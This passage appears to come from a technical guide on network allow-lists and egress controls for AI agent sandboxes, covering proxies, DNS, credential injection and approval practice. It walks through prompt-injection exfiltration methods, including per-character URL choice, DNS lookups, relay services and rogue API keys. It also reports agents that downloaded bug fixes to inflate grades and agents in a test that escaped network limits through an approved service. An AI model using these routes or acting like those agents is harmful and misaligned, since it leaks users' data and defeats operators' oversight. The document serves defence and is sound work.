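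### What each enforcement point can read

| Enforcement point | What it can read | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool code | The whole request, and the user and task behind it | Requests from other libraries and programs | Every tool needs the check |
| Proxy without decryption | Host name and port | Path, method and content | The operator has to close every other route |
| Proxy with decryption | The whole request | Protocols it can't interpret | It handles secrets in plain text and breaks some programs |
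| Firewall reading the TLS server name | Numeric address, port and server name | Path, method and content | Its rules are coarse, and a program can misstate the name |
| Name resolver | Each name that a program looks up | Connections to numeric addresses, and everything after the lookup | It needs a second control beside it |

Only the tool's code can easily check which user a request is for, or what the model has already read. A proxy just receives traffic from a machine. Freestyle, which provides sandboxes, tells its customers to identify each sandbox at the proxy by its private IP address. If each task has its own sandbox, the proxy can apply a different list to each task. Tasks that share a sandbox must share a list that covers all of them.

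Unlike a proxy, a firewall doesn't make the outside connection itself. The program supplies both the IP address and the server name, so a firewall that checks only the name could approve a connection to a different machine. Comparing the address with the name's DNS records helps, but many unrelated sites can share one address. Encrypted Client Hello, a newer TLS feature, hides the real server name from the firewall, which must then refuse such connections or allow them without checking the name.

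The resolver is the easiest of these points to set up but the weakest by itself. AWS's *Network architecture*, which documents a sample deployment, warns that the deployment's DNS firewall does not stop a program from connecting directly to an IP address. Such a connection needs no DNS lookup, so the resolver never receives a request it could block.

### Getting the traffic to the proxy

A proxy checks every request only if no other route exists. Many programs read the proxy's address from an environment variable that the operator sets in the sandbox, but a program that doesn't use the variable connects directly. The operator therefore also needs a network rule that blocks all connections except those to the proxy.

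Alternatively, the network can redirect traffic to a proxy without the program's cooperation, which is called transparent proxying. In Freestyle's guide, the sandbox's default route leads to another machine, which diverts web traffic on TCP ports 80 and 443 into the proxy. The machine rejects UDP traffic on port 443 because HTTP/3, the newest version of HTTP, would otherwise bypass inspection. Programs then fall back to an older version that the proxy can read. All other traffic goes out normally, so this setup is useful for inspecting web traffic but would need more blocking rules to enforce an allow-list.

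The two arrangements also handle name lookups differently. A program configured to use a proxy lets the proxy look up names, so the sandbox needs no resolver. Behind a transparent proxy, the program looks up the name itself before connecting, so the sandbox needs a working resolver. That resolver can provide a way out of the sandbox, as it did in Amazon's AgentCore.

### Reading inside an encrypted connection

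Suppose the company wants its assistant to read stock levels from `api.supplier.example` but not place orders there. Both operations use the same host, so the rule has to distinguish them by path and method. HTTPS encrypts the path and method, so a proxy can read them only if it impersonates the supplier's server and decrypts the request.

1. The program in the sandbox asks for a connection to `api.supplier.example`.
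2. The proxy creates a certificate for that host and signs it with its own certificate authority (an issuer of certificates). The operator has already told the sandbox to trust this issuer.
3. The program accepts the certificate and sends its request. The proxy decrypts the request and compares its host, path and method with the rules.
4. If the rules permit the request, the proxy opens a second encrypted connection to the real supplier, verifies the supplier's certificate and forwards the request.

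Freestyle points out that inspection gives the proxy access to credentials, cookies and message bodies in plain text. An attacker who breaks into the proxy can read all of these, and careless logging can leave copies on disk. The program can also no longer verify the supplier's certificate, so if the proxy skips that check in step 4, nothing else will detect an impostor.

The issuer's private key is a further risk, since anyone who obtains it can impersonate any website to any machine that trusts the issuer. Cloudflare (2026), an internet infrastructure company, limits this risk by creating a separate, short-lived certificate authority for each sandbox, so a stolen key would work against only one sandbox and only for a short time. Each key also stays in a process outside its sandbox.

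Some programs stop working when a proxy decrypts their traffic. A program that accepts only one particular certificate for a site will reject the proxy's replacement. A program that identifies itself with its own certificate can't do so through the proxy, because it never connects directly to the real server. Operators usually exempt those hosts from decryption, but the proxy then can't enforce path or method rules for them.

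### Avalon-M1: rules that change before the agent starts

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of a language model whose copies work together in groups on programming and research tasks. The agents have a root shell and can change almost any file in their sandbox, so the researchers trust nothing inside it and keep the network rules in a proxy outside. An agent's network rules may also need to change during a job.

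The researchers added these rules because agents were looking up the answers. Many tasks asked an agent to fix a bug in a public project, and the project's history contained the fix. After the researchers removed the fix from the history, agents in 24 of 66 sessions in one audit downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, against 0.05 for the others. The researchers could not always cut off the network entirely, because preparing a task involved downloading code and installing packages.

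The proxy now handles a task as follows.

1. The task's software prepares the sandbox under a broad policy that permits the necessary downloads.
2. Before the agent's first command, the software tells the proxy to switch to the agent's policy.
3. The proxy closes every connection that began under the old policy, including any still waiting for a reply. It confirms the switch only when the new policy is in force.
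4. The agent starts work. The proxy decrypts each request and compares its host, path and method with an ordered list of rules. Specific rules that allow or deny requests come first, followed by ready-made sets for common package registries. The proxy refuses whatever remains.
5. A refused program receives an HTTP 403 with the reason, so it fails at once instead of waiting for a reply.

Step 3 matters because a connection can stay open for a long time. If the proxy applied the new rules only to new connections, a program left running from the preparation stage could give the agent a route that the new policy forbids.

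The order of the rules in step 4 lets an operator make an exception to a broad permission. For example, packages for the Go programming language come from one public host, which also serves later versions of the project the agent has to fix. The policy first denies the paths of that project and its copies, then allows the rest of the host. A list that contained only hosts would have to either allow access to the fix or block every Go package.

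The proxy can also run in an audit mode that logs the requests it would normally refuse but lets them through. Zarov and colleagues don't say how many agents still obtained fixes after the change, so their account is more useful as an explanation of the design than as evidence of how well it works.

### Kubernetes: from names to addresses

Kubernetes is a system for running containers across many machines. Its standard network rules use numeric addresses, which suit internal machines but not outside services whose addresses change. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) therefore recommends an extension that accepts host names. The paper's sample policy uses Cilium, an open-source networking product.

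1. The operator refuses all connections to and from the agent's containers by default.
2. A rule allows the agent to query the cluster's resolver, and Cilium reads the answers.
3. When the agent looks up the one approved outside host, an address for calling a language model, Cilium allows connections to the numeric addresses in the answer on port 443.
4. A final rule allows connections to an internal gateway, which passes tool calls to servers that hold the credentials. The agent has no direct route to the interface that controls the cluster.

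Cilium doesn't decrypt traffic under this policy, so programs need no new certificates and Cilium never handles their secrets. Without decryption, though, the policy can't limit paths or methods. After the DNS lookup, it permits IP addresses rather than names, so the agent may be able to reach other sites that share the approved host's address.

The sample policy has a more serious gap in step 2, where the lookup rule contains the pattern `*`. This lets the agent look up any name, even one it isn't allowed to connect to, and leak data in the lookup. The operator can close this gap by limiting lookups to the approved host and the cluster's own names.

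Support for name-based rules varies by cloud provider. According to Podala Narasimha, Microsoft charges extra for them and warns of slower performance above roughly 1,000 requests a second from one pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers. Google supports them with one of its networking options but tracks at most 50 addresses for each name. Amazon's standard network plugin doesn't support them, so operators there need to install Cilium or force traffic through a proxy. The paper proposes experiments to test the whole design but reports no measurements.

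*A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, a post by the hosting company Vercel, recommends combining name rules and address rules, for example to permit one private service while blocking the rest of the private network.

### A proxy that adds the credentials

Many approved services require a key. An agent that has the key can leak it in a reply or a log, or injected text can cause the agent to send it elsewhere. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) compares three ways to handle this.

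The simplest way to give a sandbox access to an API is to put an ordinary API token in it, but the operator then has to trust that nothing will leak the token. A second way is to give the sandbox a token that only proves its identity, which it exchanges for a short-lived access token. This limits how long a stolen token works, but many services don't support the exchange. A third way is to use a proxy that adds the real credential to outgoing requests, so the sandbox never has it. Cloudflare sells such a proxy and so has an interest in the comparison, but keeping the credential out of the sandbox is a real advantage.

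In Cloudflare's version, a small program called an outbound Worker runs on the same machine as the sandbox but outside it.

1. The agent sends a request to a private code host without a key.
2. The network passes the request to the Worker assigned to that host.
3. The Worker finds the key in its own storage. It can use the sandbox's identifier to choose a different key for each sandbox.
4. The Worker adds the key to a header, sends the request and returns the reply to the sandbox.

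An operator can replace the key without touching the sandbox, and injected text can't extract a key that was never there. (A service that repeats the request's headers in its reply could still reveal it, so the Worker may need to filter replies from such a service.)

The agent can still use the key while it is running. If the key permits deletions, any request the Worker forwards can delete data, no matter whose text prompted it. The Worker is then another confused deputy. Operators can reduce the risk by using a key with few permissions, or by having the Worker check the method and path before adding the key. Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic* gives one example that refuses everything except GET requests, and another that grants access to a storage service while a setup script runs, then revokes it.

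The GET rule in that example applies to every destination, so it is not an allow-list. An agent could still put data in a URL and send it to any site. Cloudflare has a separate `allowedHosts` setting for destinations, and a sandbox that handles private data needs both.

Coverage also depends on the product and the port. According to a preview of Cloudflare's documentation, Workers receive only web traffic on ports 80 and 443, so an operator has to block other ports separately. Sandboxes inspect HTTPS by default, but Cloudflare's plain Containers product does so only if the developer turns it on. A GET-only rule copied from Sandboxes to Containers could therefore apply to unencrypted requests but not to HTTPS.

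### Name lookups as a way out: AgentCore

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a service for running AI agents. Its Code Interpreter tool runs agent-written code in one of three network modes. Public mode gives the code full internet access. VPC mode connects it to a virtual private cloud, a private network that the customer configures. Amazon originally described the third, Sandbox mode, as "complete isolation with no external access".

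That description was wrong, because the code could reach Amazon's S3 storage and look up any public domain name. BeyondTrust (2026), a security company, showed that lookups alone were enough to send data out and receive instructions back. An attacker first had to get code into the interpreter, but the interpreter is meant to run code from an agent, and a manipulated agent might write whatever an attacker asked for. The amount of data at risk depended on the permissions the customer had given the interpreter. BeyondTrust concluded that open name resolution can undermine a sandbox's isolation.

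BeyondTrust reported the problem on 1 September 2025. Amazon deployed a fix two months later but withdrew it within weeks. In December, it told BeyondTrust that it would change the documentation instead. Amazon said publicly that the service was "operating as expected", because the code needs name resolution to use S3, and pointed customers who wanted complete isolation to VPC mode. The Hacker News reported in March 2026 that Amazon also recommended a DNS firewall.

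Amazon later changed its position and closed the exit in sandbox mode on 15 April 2026, a month after the flaw became public, according to BeyondTrust's updated account. Access to S3 had only ever required lookups of Amazon's own domain names, not of every name on the internet.

The advice to use VPC mode was incomplete without the DNS firewall. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, had reported the same problem in November 2025, and Amazon told it that customers could add a DNS firewall to VPC mode to prevent leaks through lookups. In *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, Gebala tested what happens with and without the firewall by running the same code in each mode on 26 April 2026.

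| Mode | Connections to outside websites | Lookups of outside names |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Sandbox | Failed | Failed |
| VPC, no DNS firewall | Failed | Succeeded |
| VPC, with DNS firewall | Failed | Failed |

Gebala's private network had no route to the internet, yet outside names still resolved. By default, code in a VPC sends its lookups to Amazon's resolver, which can reach outside name servers even when the code cannot. Gebala tested one account in one region and did not try to send data out through these lookups. But BeyondTrust and Unit 42 had both sent data out this way in sandbox mode, so a customer would be unwise to assume it would fail here.

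A compliance check can miss this difference. AWS's *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check* marks an interpreter as non-compliant if it uses public or sandbox mode. Because the rule checks only the mode, it passes a VPC with open lookups and flags the repaired sandbox mode that blocked them in Gebala's test. An operator needs to test name resolution from inside the environment, as Gebala did.

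### Requests that someone else sends

Even if an operator controls every connection from its own servers, its allow-list cannot block a request that another party makes in response to something the agent wrote, because that request never passes through the operator's enforcement point.

Many chat applications fetch a linked page to show a preview with its title and a picture below the message. When the assistant posts a link in the company's chat application and the application does this, the request comes from the chat provider's servers, often before anyone has clicked. If injected text made the assistant put private data in the URL, the site's owner receives that data as soon as the preview loads. The operator's proxy records only a permitted message to the chat service.

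The operator can turn off link previews for the assistant's messages, if the application allows it. Otherwise, the code that posts the message can check each link against the allow-list and remove those that don't match. This check also has to cover web addresses in plain text, because chat applications often turn them into links.

**Images in the answer.** If the application displays the model's answer as a formatted page, the user's browser automatically requests any image whose address the answer includes. The request can leak data to an outside site, as a preview can. It can also reach internal services, because an employee's computer may have access to some that the assistant's server does not.

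A web application can have the browser enforce a list by sending a content security policy that specifies which hosts a page may load images from. An application that doesn't need outside images can permit only its own host. The policy doesn't stop a user from clicking a link, so the application should also show each link's full destination or remove links to unapproved sites.

**Tools that the model provider runs.** Some model providers offer web search or code execution as part of their API. The company's server sends one request to the provider, whose machines run the search or code. The company's proxy handles only the connection to the provider, which is an approved host. The tool's own requests start from the provider's network, so they normally can't reach the company's internal addresses, but they can carry data from the prompt to outside sites.

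Houlamy and colleagues close this route in SplitBench with a relay, a separate program that handles all requests to the model provider. By default, it forwards only requests for the model's output and blocks other services in the provider's API, including hosted search, code execution and file storage. Test runs share one account, so an agent could otherwise use file storage to leave information for a later run. The relay also adds the provider's key itself, so the agent cannot use the key elsewhere.

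A name-based rule like the one in the Kubernetes design can't make these distinctions, because every service has the same address. A company that needs hosted search has to rely on the provider's settings, which in some products include a list of domains to search. The provider enforces that list, and the company can't confirm this from its own logs.

### When the check does not start

An enforcement point can also fail by not running. GitLab, a platform for storing and building software, lets AI agents work on a customer's code in automated jobs. It runs these jobs in Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime, which limits access to files and checks network requests against a list of permitted domains. The runtime can start only if it is present in the container image and the job has certain operating system permissions.

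According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, if the runtime is missing or can't start, the job runs without it unless the customer has made the sandbox compulsory. An earlier version of the page called this "graceful fallback" and said the job would continue with a warning. A team can easily trigger this by accident if it builds its own image and leaves out the runtime. Its jobs still work, and the warning may go unread in an automated log.

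Such a default exists because a compulsory sandbox can stop legitimate work. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) records that some of the company's agent jobs couldn't start in June 2026 after a change to the default configuration. The sandbox's proxy did not support WebSocket upgrades, which turn a web request into a lasting two-way connection. Jobs with custom set-ups were unaffected. GitLab released a fix, but a customer with urgent work might have been tempted to run without the sandbox in the meantime.

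Zarov and colleagues found that the grading software in their own training system had been running submitted programs with full access to the file system. The programs were supposed to run in a sandbox, but it couldn't start under the system's permissions, so the software ran them without it and gave no warning. In one task, which asked agents to write a database server in Rust, a submitted program started a Python server instead, which the sandbox should have prevented.

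They nevertheless decided against making that sandbox compulsory, because an agent could have deliberately disabled it and turned every grade into an error. They moved the important checks to the build stage instead. This objection is weaker for network access, because an agent that breaks its own connection can interrupt its work but can't use the failure to reach an unapproved address.

The safest arrangement makes the proxy the only route out. In SplitBench, the agent's environment has no direct connection to the outside, so the agent has no web access if the proxy fails to start. If a redirect rule sends web traffic to the proxy instead, a missing rule may let the agent reach the web without going through the proxy.

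GitLab customers can get a similar result by making the sandbox mandatory. In any system, the job can also test the restriction before the agent starts, as Davidovich and colleagues did before each run. The job should try to connect to a harmless unlisted host by name and by IP address, and try to look up an unlisted name. If any attempt succeeds, the job should stop.

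## What an approved destination can still be used for

Even if the proxy is the only route out, the host matches an entry on the list, and the connection goes to the right machine, the operator does not control what that machine does next. The fifth condition for an allow-list is that an approved destination does not pass requests or data to an unapproved party. Some services break this condition by forwarding requests, and others by storing whatever strangers send them. A service with a security flaw may also let a caller use its network access, which is often wider than the caller's own.

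### Services that forward requests

An approved host can act as a relay, fetching another address from its own servers and returning the result. With a redirect, the tool can check the new address before following it. Translation sites, web archives and screenshot services all act as relays for legitimate reasons. The operator's proxy log shows only the approved host, because the relayed address is inside the query or the body of the request.

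Suppose the company approves a translation service so that its assistant can read a foreign supplier's notices. If the service accepts any public URL, the assistant can reach the whole public web through that one entry, and an attacker can receive data in the URLs that the service fetches. A proxy that decrypts traffic could also check the URL inside each request, but only after somebody has worked out where each service puts it. It is simpler to have the tool fetch the notice under its own allow-list and send the service plain text to translate.

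The relay may also be part of the assistant's own product. *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*, from trackr.live, describes a group of leaks, including EchoLeak (2025) and SearchLeak (2026), in which injected text led the model to put conversation data into an image URL. Either the user's browser or an approved back-end service then fetched the image.

Emails to an agent's own user can also leak data. Willison (2026), who keeps a public log of exfiltration cases, describes one in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work. The agent could email its user without approval. When the user opened such a message, the mail program loaded any outside images in it. The image addresses could carry data to an outside server, including links that open the user's stored files without a login. Blocking outside images in messages that an agent writes would prevent this leak.

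### Hosts that store content for strangers

Operators usually have to approve a package registry and a code host for coding agents, because builds fail without them. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) points out that anyone with a free account can publish on GitHub or on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Injected text can lead an agent to publish private data on either site, where the attacker can download it. The agent can also pick up further malicious instructions from GitHub.

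A rule that permits only GET requests stops an agent from publishing packages, but it doesn't work for every service. Google Forms accepts submissions through GET requests and shares the host `docs.google.com` with ordinary documents. In January 2026, Willison reported an attack that used such a submission to steal data from the email application Superhuman. When a user asked the assistant to summarise recent mail, a malicious email made it send the contents of dozens of other messages to an attacker's form. The application's content security policy, the browser-enforced list described earlier, allowed images from `docs.google.com`. A policy limited to the paths the application needed could have excluded Google Forms. Superhuman fixed the flaw.

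Sometimes only the credential distinguishes a malicious request from a legitimate one. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, limits outgoing traffic to a list of domains that includes Anthropic's own API. PromptArmor showed that injected text could give the agent an attacker's API key and make it upload the user's files to the attacker's account. The agent might legitimately use both the host and the path in that request. A proxy that adds credentials, like Cloudflare's, can prevent this if it also removes any key the agent supplies.

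Default allow-lists need checking too. Willison reports that the list in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, included `webhook.site`, which exists to record incoming requests for whoever set up the receiving page. ChatGPT's link check had a similar gap. It accepted an address on Azure's shared storage domain, where the researcher Johann Rehberger had an account, according to his Embrace The Red blog post *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*.

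An approved domain can also get a new owner. Salesforce let one of its domains expire but left it in the content security policy for its AI agents. Researchers at Noma Security registered the domain in 2025 and received customer data on their own server. Salesforce corrected the policy and added a separate list for links that its agents write.

Long before AI assistants, security specialists disagreed about whether content security policies were supposed to prevent data leaks. Van Acker, Hausknecht and Sabelfeld documented this disagreement in *Data Exfiltration in the Face of CSP* and found that some protections relied on false assumptions about these policies.

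PromptArmor recommends judging a domain by what an attacker could do there. The first three rows of the table below are based on its questions, and the last column lists ways to narrow each permission.

| What the host offers | Example | Narrower permission |
|---|---|---|
| Customer addresses whose visits the customer can monitor | A rented cloud machine | The full host name of one known customer |
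| Uploads with any valid key | A model provider's API | A proxy that sends only the company's key |
| Submissions to a place that anyone can create | An online form | Only the paths that the task needs |
| Files that anyone can publish | A package registry | A read-only internal copy |

PromptArmor would also keep the personal website of a little-known individual off the list of any agent that handles sensitive data.

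### Services with more network access than the caller

An internal copy of a package registry, called a mirror, lets agents get packages without contacting the public registry. But the mirror has to download those packages, so it usually has internet access that the agents lack. If it has a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw, an agent may be able to make it contact other sites as well. The mirror is then a confused deputy, and the agent can use it to reach sites that aren't on the agent's allow-list.

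According to OpenAI, agents in an internal security test in July 2026 used a flaw in an approved internal service to reach the internet, which they were not permitted to access, and then broke into systems at Hugging Face.

OpenAI's report uses "transitive" access to mean reaching the internet through another system. OpenAI's planned architecture bars high-risk workloads from both direct and transitive internet access, and limits them to a cached service that supplies web content for specific jobs. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that these workloads can contact. Separate controls at the sandbox and in the wider cluster limit network access, so a failure in one should not open a route out. The report says some of this work is still in progress.

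An operator can apply the same reasoning to a much smaller system. For each approved service, it should find out where that service can connect and assume that a compromised agent could connect there too. The company's package mirror needs its own allow-list, with the public registry as the only outside destination. Agents should be allowed to read packages from the mirror but not to upload files or change settings.

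### The trusted domain in ChatGPT's link check

OpenAI began checking links in ChatGPT's answers in December 2023, with a function called `url_safe`. The application sends each URL to OpenAI's servers, which determine whether the user's browser may display the link or load the image. Tenable inferred from experiments (*HackedGPT*, 2025) that the result depends partly on how trusted the domain is, whether the URL has parameters, and what the conversation contains.

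The function always accepted `bing.com`, according to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass*. Each link in Bing's search results goes to an address on `bing.com`, which records the click and redirects the browser to the listed site. Any site in Bing's index therefore had an address that passed the check, including sites Tenable had set up for the test. OpenAI's server checked the `bing.com` address but could not check the destination, because the user's browser followed the redirect.

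Tenable reported the flaw on 10 December 2024, and OpenAI acknowledged it that day. Tenable asked for an update six times, but the flaw was still open when it published its advisory, TRA-2025-06. A separate Tenable advisory, *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface*, records that OpenAI improved the link check in spring 2025. In November 2025, Tenable wrote that several of its demonstrations still worked in ChatGPT 5, but it didn't date each test.

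Bing's links had fixed text, so the model could not add a secret to them. Tenable still got private data out by having the model choose among several links, a technique that was also a problem for later defences.

### OpenAI's rule for public URLs

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) gives two reasons why a list of trusted sites is not enough. Many legitimate sites have redirects that can lead to an attacker's server. People also visit far more sites than a list can cover, so a strict list produces frequent warnings, which users learn to click through without reading.

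The first reason applies when a tool checks only the first address. A tool can avoid the problem by checking every redirect, although a product whose links open in the user's browser often can't do this. The second reason matters for a consumer product like ChatGPT, but much less for the company's delivery assistant, which needs only five or six hosts.

OpenAI's alternative permits exact URLs instead of whole sites.

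1. A crawler collects URLs from public pages. It has no access to conversations, accounts or other personal data.
2. When an agent is about to fetch a URL automatically, the software looks for that exact URL in the crawler's index.
3. If the URL is there, the agent fetches it.
4. If it isn't, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. The user can then decide whether to open it.

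A URL already published independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. If injected text tells the model to append a private email address to a link, the resulting URL will almost certainly be missing from the index of published URLs. To get it listed there, the attacker would have had to publish the same URL in advance, which would require already knowing the address.

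OpenAI's rule is still an allow-list, but a crawler builds it and each entry allows only one URL. If a list approves whole domains, a model can put a secret in a URL on an approved site, and a redirect there may forward the secret to an attacker. OpenAI's rule fixes the URL before the model reads anything private, so the model can't add a secret for a redirect to forward.

OpenAI claims only that the safeguards prevent an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the URL itself. It does not promise that a page is trustworthy, free of malicious instructions or safe to browse. The rule does not restrict who can receive a form, an upload or an email, so those need other controls. The fetching software still has to refuse internal addresses.

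Theobald (2026), in *When Security Becomes a Risk Factor*, describes research on services that scan links for malware and then publish the URLs, some of which expose sensitive user data. A crawler that found such a URL could add it to the index, and an agent might then automatically open a link whose owner meant it for one person. This does little to help an attacker extract a new secret, since the secret would have to be public already.

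### When the choice of link is the message

Even if a model can open only fixed URLs, an attacker who assigns a meaning to each one can learn something from which of them the model opens. A choice between two URLs, for example, can reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question.

*ZombieAgent*, by the security vendor Radware, describes a way around an earlier restriction in ChatGPT. OpenAI had stopped the model from altering URLs, so it could open them only as supplied. But an attacker could supply the URLs, for instance in an email that the user asked ChatGPT to read. Radware provided a separate URL for each character and had the model spell out private data by opening them in turn. Radware reported the flaw in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

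Anthropic's fetching tool had a similar weakness. Claude could open a URL only if it came from the user, a search result or a page that the tool had already fetched. Links on fetched pages were derived addresses, and a page's owner could add any number of them. Ayush Paul, whose finding Willison reported in July 2026, used such links to learn a user's name, home city and employer. In response, Anthropic stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages. This blocks Paul's method, but the tool can no longer go from a contents page to its chapters unless the chapters also appear in a search.

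OpenAI's index makes the attack harder because the attacker's URLs must be in it before the attack begins. However, a large blog probably already has 36 indexed pages, enough to assign one to each letter and digit, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. Embrace The Red reports that OpenAI's *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, the paper that accompanied the January announcement, acknowledges this remaining leak.

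### How much each request can reveal

If an attacker can observe visits to *N* different URLs, one request lets the attacker distinguish at most *N* possible secrets. That is log₂ *N* bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A series of *k* requests can distinguish up to *N*ᵏ secrets, or *k* × log₂ *N* bits.

With 36 URLs, each request carries at most about 5.17 bits. A random 20-character secret drawn from 36 letters and digits contains about 103 bits, so the attacker needs at least 20 requests to obtain all of it. If the software stops the agent after three requests, at most about 15.5 bits get out, leaving about 3 × 10²⁶ possible secrets, too many to try.

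More URLs increase the amount per request, though slowly.

| Observable URLs | Bits per request, at most | Requests needed for the 20-character secret | Bits released by three requests, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 104 | 3 |
| 36 | 5.2 | 20 | 15.5 |
| 1,296 | 10.3 | 10 | 31.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 6 | 59.8 |

If a rule approves a whole domain and the model can freely write 2,000 characters of the URL, a single request can carry more than 10,000 bits. An exact-URL rule still leaks some information, but far less.

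These figures count only which URLs the model requests and in what order. Controlling the timing of requests might let a model convey a little more, but in practice it would probably convey less, because it has to follow the attacker's encoding without mistakes.

The protection a limit gives depends on the secret. Three requests don't reveal a useful part of a random access key, but they can reveal a four-digit PIN, which contains only 13.3 bits. A single request can reveal whether somebody has a particular illness. Embrace The Red also describes small leaks like these as still straightforward.

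The same arithmetic applies to an ordinary API on a company's allow-list. If the assistant can look up any eight-digit order number on the supplier's site, each of the 100 million possible requests can carry up to 26.6 bits to anyone who can read the supplier's logs. Four requests could carry the 20-character secret. The tool's code could instead accept only order numbers in the company's own records. With 50 open orders, the maximum falls to 5.6 bits per request.

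### Caching and limits on requests

To make repeated visits less useful to an attacker, Embrace The Red suggests that the software either cache each page for a few minutes or refuse to open the same URL twice in a session. Either way, the site gets only the first request, so an attacker who assigns one page to each character can't receive the same character twice. Tenable had noticed that ChatGPT was already doing something similar in 2025, answering questions about a page it had opened without fetching it again.

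However, the mathematical limit barely changes. If the visits arrive in order, opening each of the 36 pages once can still carry up to 138 bits, because there are about 2^138 ways to order 36 pages. In theory, 23 visits would be enough for the 20-character secret, though the model would have to do an awkward conversion first. If the visits arrive out of order, as they may when a browser loads several images at once, the attacker learns only which pages the model opened, and the maximum drops to 36 bits.

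An attacker with more pages can avoid both difficulties. Radware used a separate URL for each character in each position, so the model never had to repeat a URL and the order in which requests arrived didn't matter. Twenty positions would take 720 URLs. OpenAI's index would have to contain all of them, but many ordinary websites have that many pages.

A cache is much more effective if the software fills it before the agent asks for anything. When the agent receives the crawler's stored copy, the site receives no request, so its owner learns nothing from the agent's choice of page. OpenAI's cached service for high-risk research workloads appears to work this way, since in the report, live fetching is a separate permission that other workloads get case by case. However, stored pages go out of date. A day-old copy is fine for an encyclopedia article but may not be for stock levels.

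Where live pages are necessary, the software can limit the number of requests. It should count them across sessions, because an attacker can collect a secret in parts. A limit of three requests per session still allows 21 requests over seven sessions, enough to leak a 20-character secret one character at a time. This is a realistic concern for assistants with long-term memory. Radware and Tenable each got ChatGPT to save malicious instructions in its memory, and the instructions took effect again in later conversations.

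A limit of three would make web research almost impossible, because an agent may open dozens of pages to answer one question. Using labels like those in the delivery example, the software could wait to apply the limit until the model has read private data. The agent would then do its public research before opening the user's files.

OpenAI now also offers users a stricter option, Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing requests to prevent the last stage of exfiltration. Willison reports that it had started rolling out to personal accounts by mid-July 2026.

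There is some evidence that ChatGPT's protections work together. *The Framing Gap* (2026) reports no leaks in 48 valid trials on the ChatGPT product, while the model leaked in up to 100 per cent of trials through the API. The researchers could not see inside the product and did not attribute the difference to any one safeguard. Zero leaks in 48 trials is also compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 6 per cent, and an attacker can make repeated attempts.

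Embrace The Red's remaining concern is that some OpenAI developers may not know about the URL check or may leave it out of a new feature. The earlier `url_safe` function, for example, was missing from ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps.

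## Who approves an endpoint, and what a strict list costs

The software that enforces an allow-list checks only whether a destination is on the list. Someone has to decide beforehand which destinations belong there, and that decision can be wrong from the start or become wrong later. A cautious approver also creates work for other people, because an agent that can't reach a site may take longer to finish a task or fail at it.

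### What an approver has to find out

The approver needs to know who controls the destination. The host name should come from the service's own documentation or contract, since a name a model suggests may belong to someone else. If strangers can publish on the host, the entry has to be narrower than the whole host. An approved service also becomes part of the agent's attack surface (InfoQ, 2026), so for an internal service it helps to know which team maintains it and how quickly they fix flaws.

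An allow-list entry should give the permitted methods and paths as well as the host, because "access to the stock system" could mean reading one figure or changing every price. The approver should decide on the credential at the same time, because a request that returns a public page without a key may return customer records with one.

An approval should lapse when the task finishes, the contract runs out, the host changes hands or the software it was granted for changes. Few of these events cause an error message, so each entry needs a named person to review it and a date after which it stops working.

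LangWatch, a vendor of monitoring software for language models, documents its own agent's access in a table that lists the reason and route for each destination. For example, all model traffic goes through a gateway in the same cluster, and the agent's command-line tool uses a key that lasts for one session. The column of reasons is worth copying because an administrator can safely delete an entry once its reason no longer holds.

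### From a task to a list

Suppose the company wants a coding agent to maintain the Python program that produces its weekly stock report. The agent needs a language model, packages from PyPI (the main Python package registry) and current figures from an internal stock service.

| Need | Host | Method and path | Credential | Approval ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | `api.model.example` | POST `/v1/responses` | The company's model key, added by the proxy | With the provider's contract |
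| Package index | `pypi.org` | GET `/simple/` | None | With the project |
| Package files | `files.pythonhosted.org` | GET `/packages/` | None | With the project |
| Stock figures | `stock.company.example`, port 8443 | GET `/v1/levels/` | A read-only token, added by the proxy | After 90 days, unless the service's owner renews it |

The three needs require four entries because PyPI keeps its index and its files on different hosts. The model entry permits only one path because the provider may also offer file storage and hosted search on the same host. The stock service has a private address, so the check on internal addresses needs an exemption for only that host and port.

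A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic could enforce only the hosts and ports in this table. Only the read-only token would then prevent the agent from changing the stock figures, which is a good reason to restrict the credential even when the list already restricts the method.

GitHub is not on the list in this example. Ordinary software copies the company's code into the sandbox before the agent starts, and a separate job publishes the result. NVIDIA also leaves GitHub out of the baseline policy for its agent sandbox, along with messaging services such as Slack and Telegram. If the agent needs one of these services, an operator adds a ready-made set of rules for it.

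### Who decides in current products

| Who decides | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor | The default list in Claude Code on the web | It has to suit every customer |
| An administrator | GitLab's group settings | The administrator may not know what each task needs |
| The project | A configuration file stored with the code | Anyone who can change the file may be able to widen the list |
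| The user | A prompt during the task | The user wants to get on with the work |

Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code now have their own controls, including network access modes and run profiles. Davidovich and colleagues adapted a 205-domain list from the Claude Code default and checked it against a benchmark's own solutions to 89 tasks. Those solutions needed 30 outside domains, and the list contained only nine of them. A default list can be much too broad for any one task and still lack a host that the task requires.

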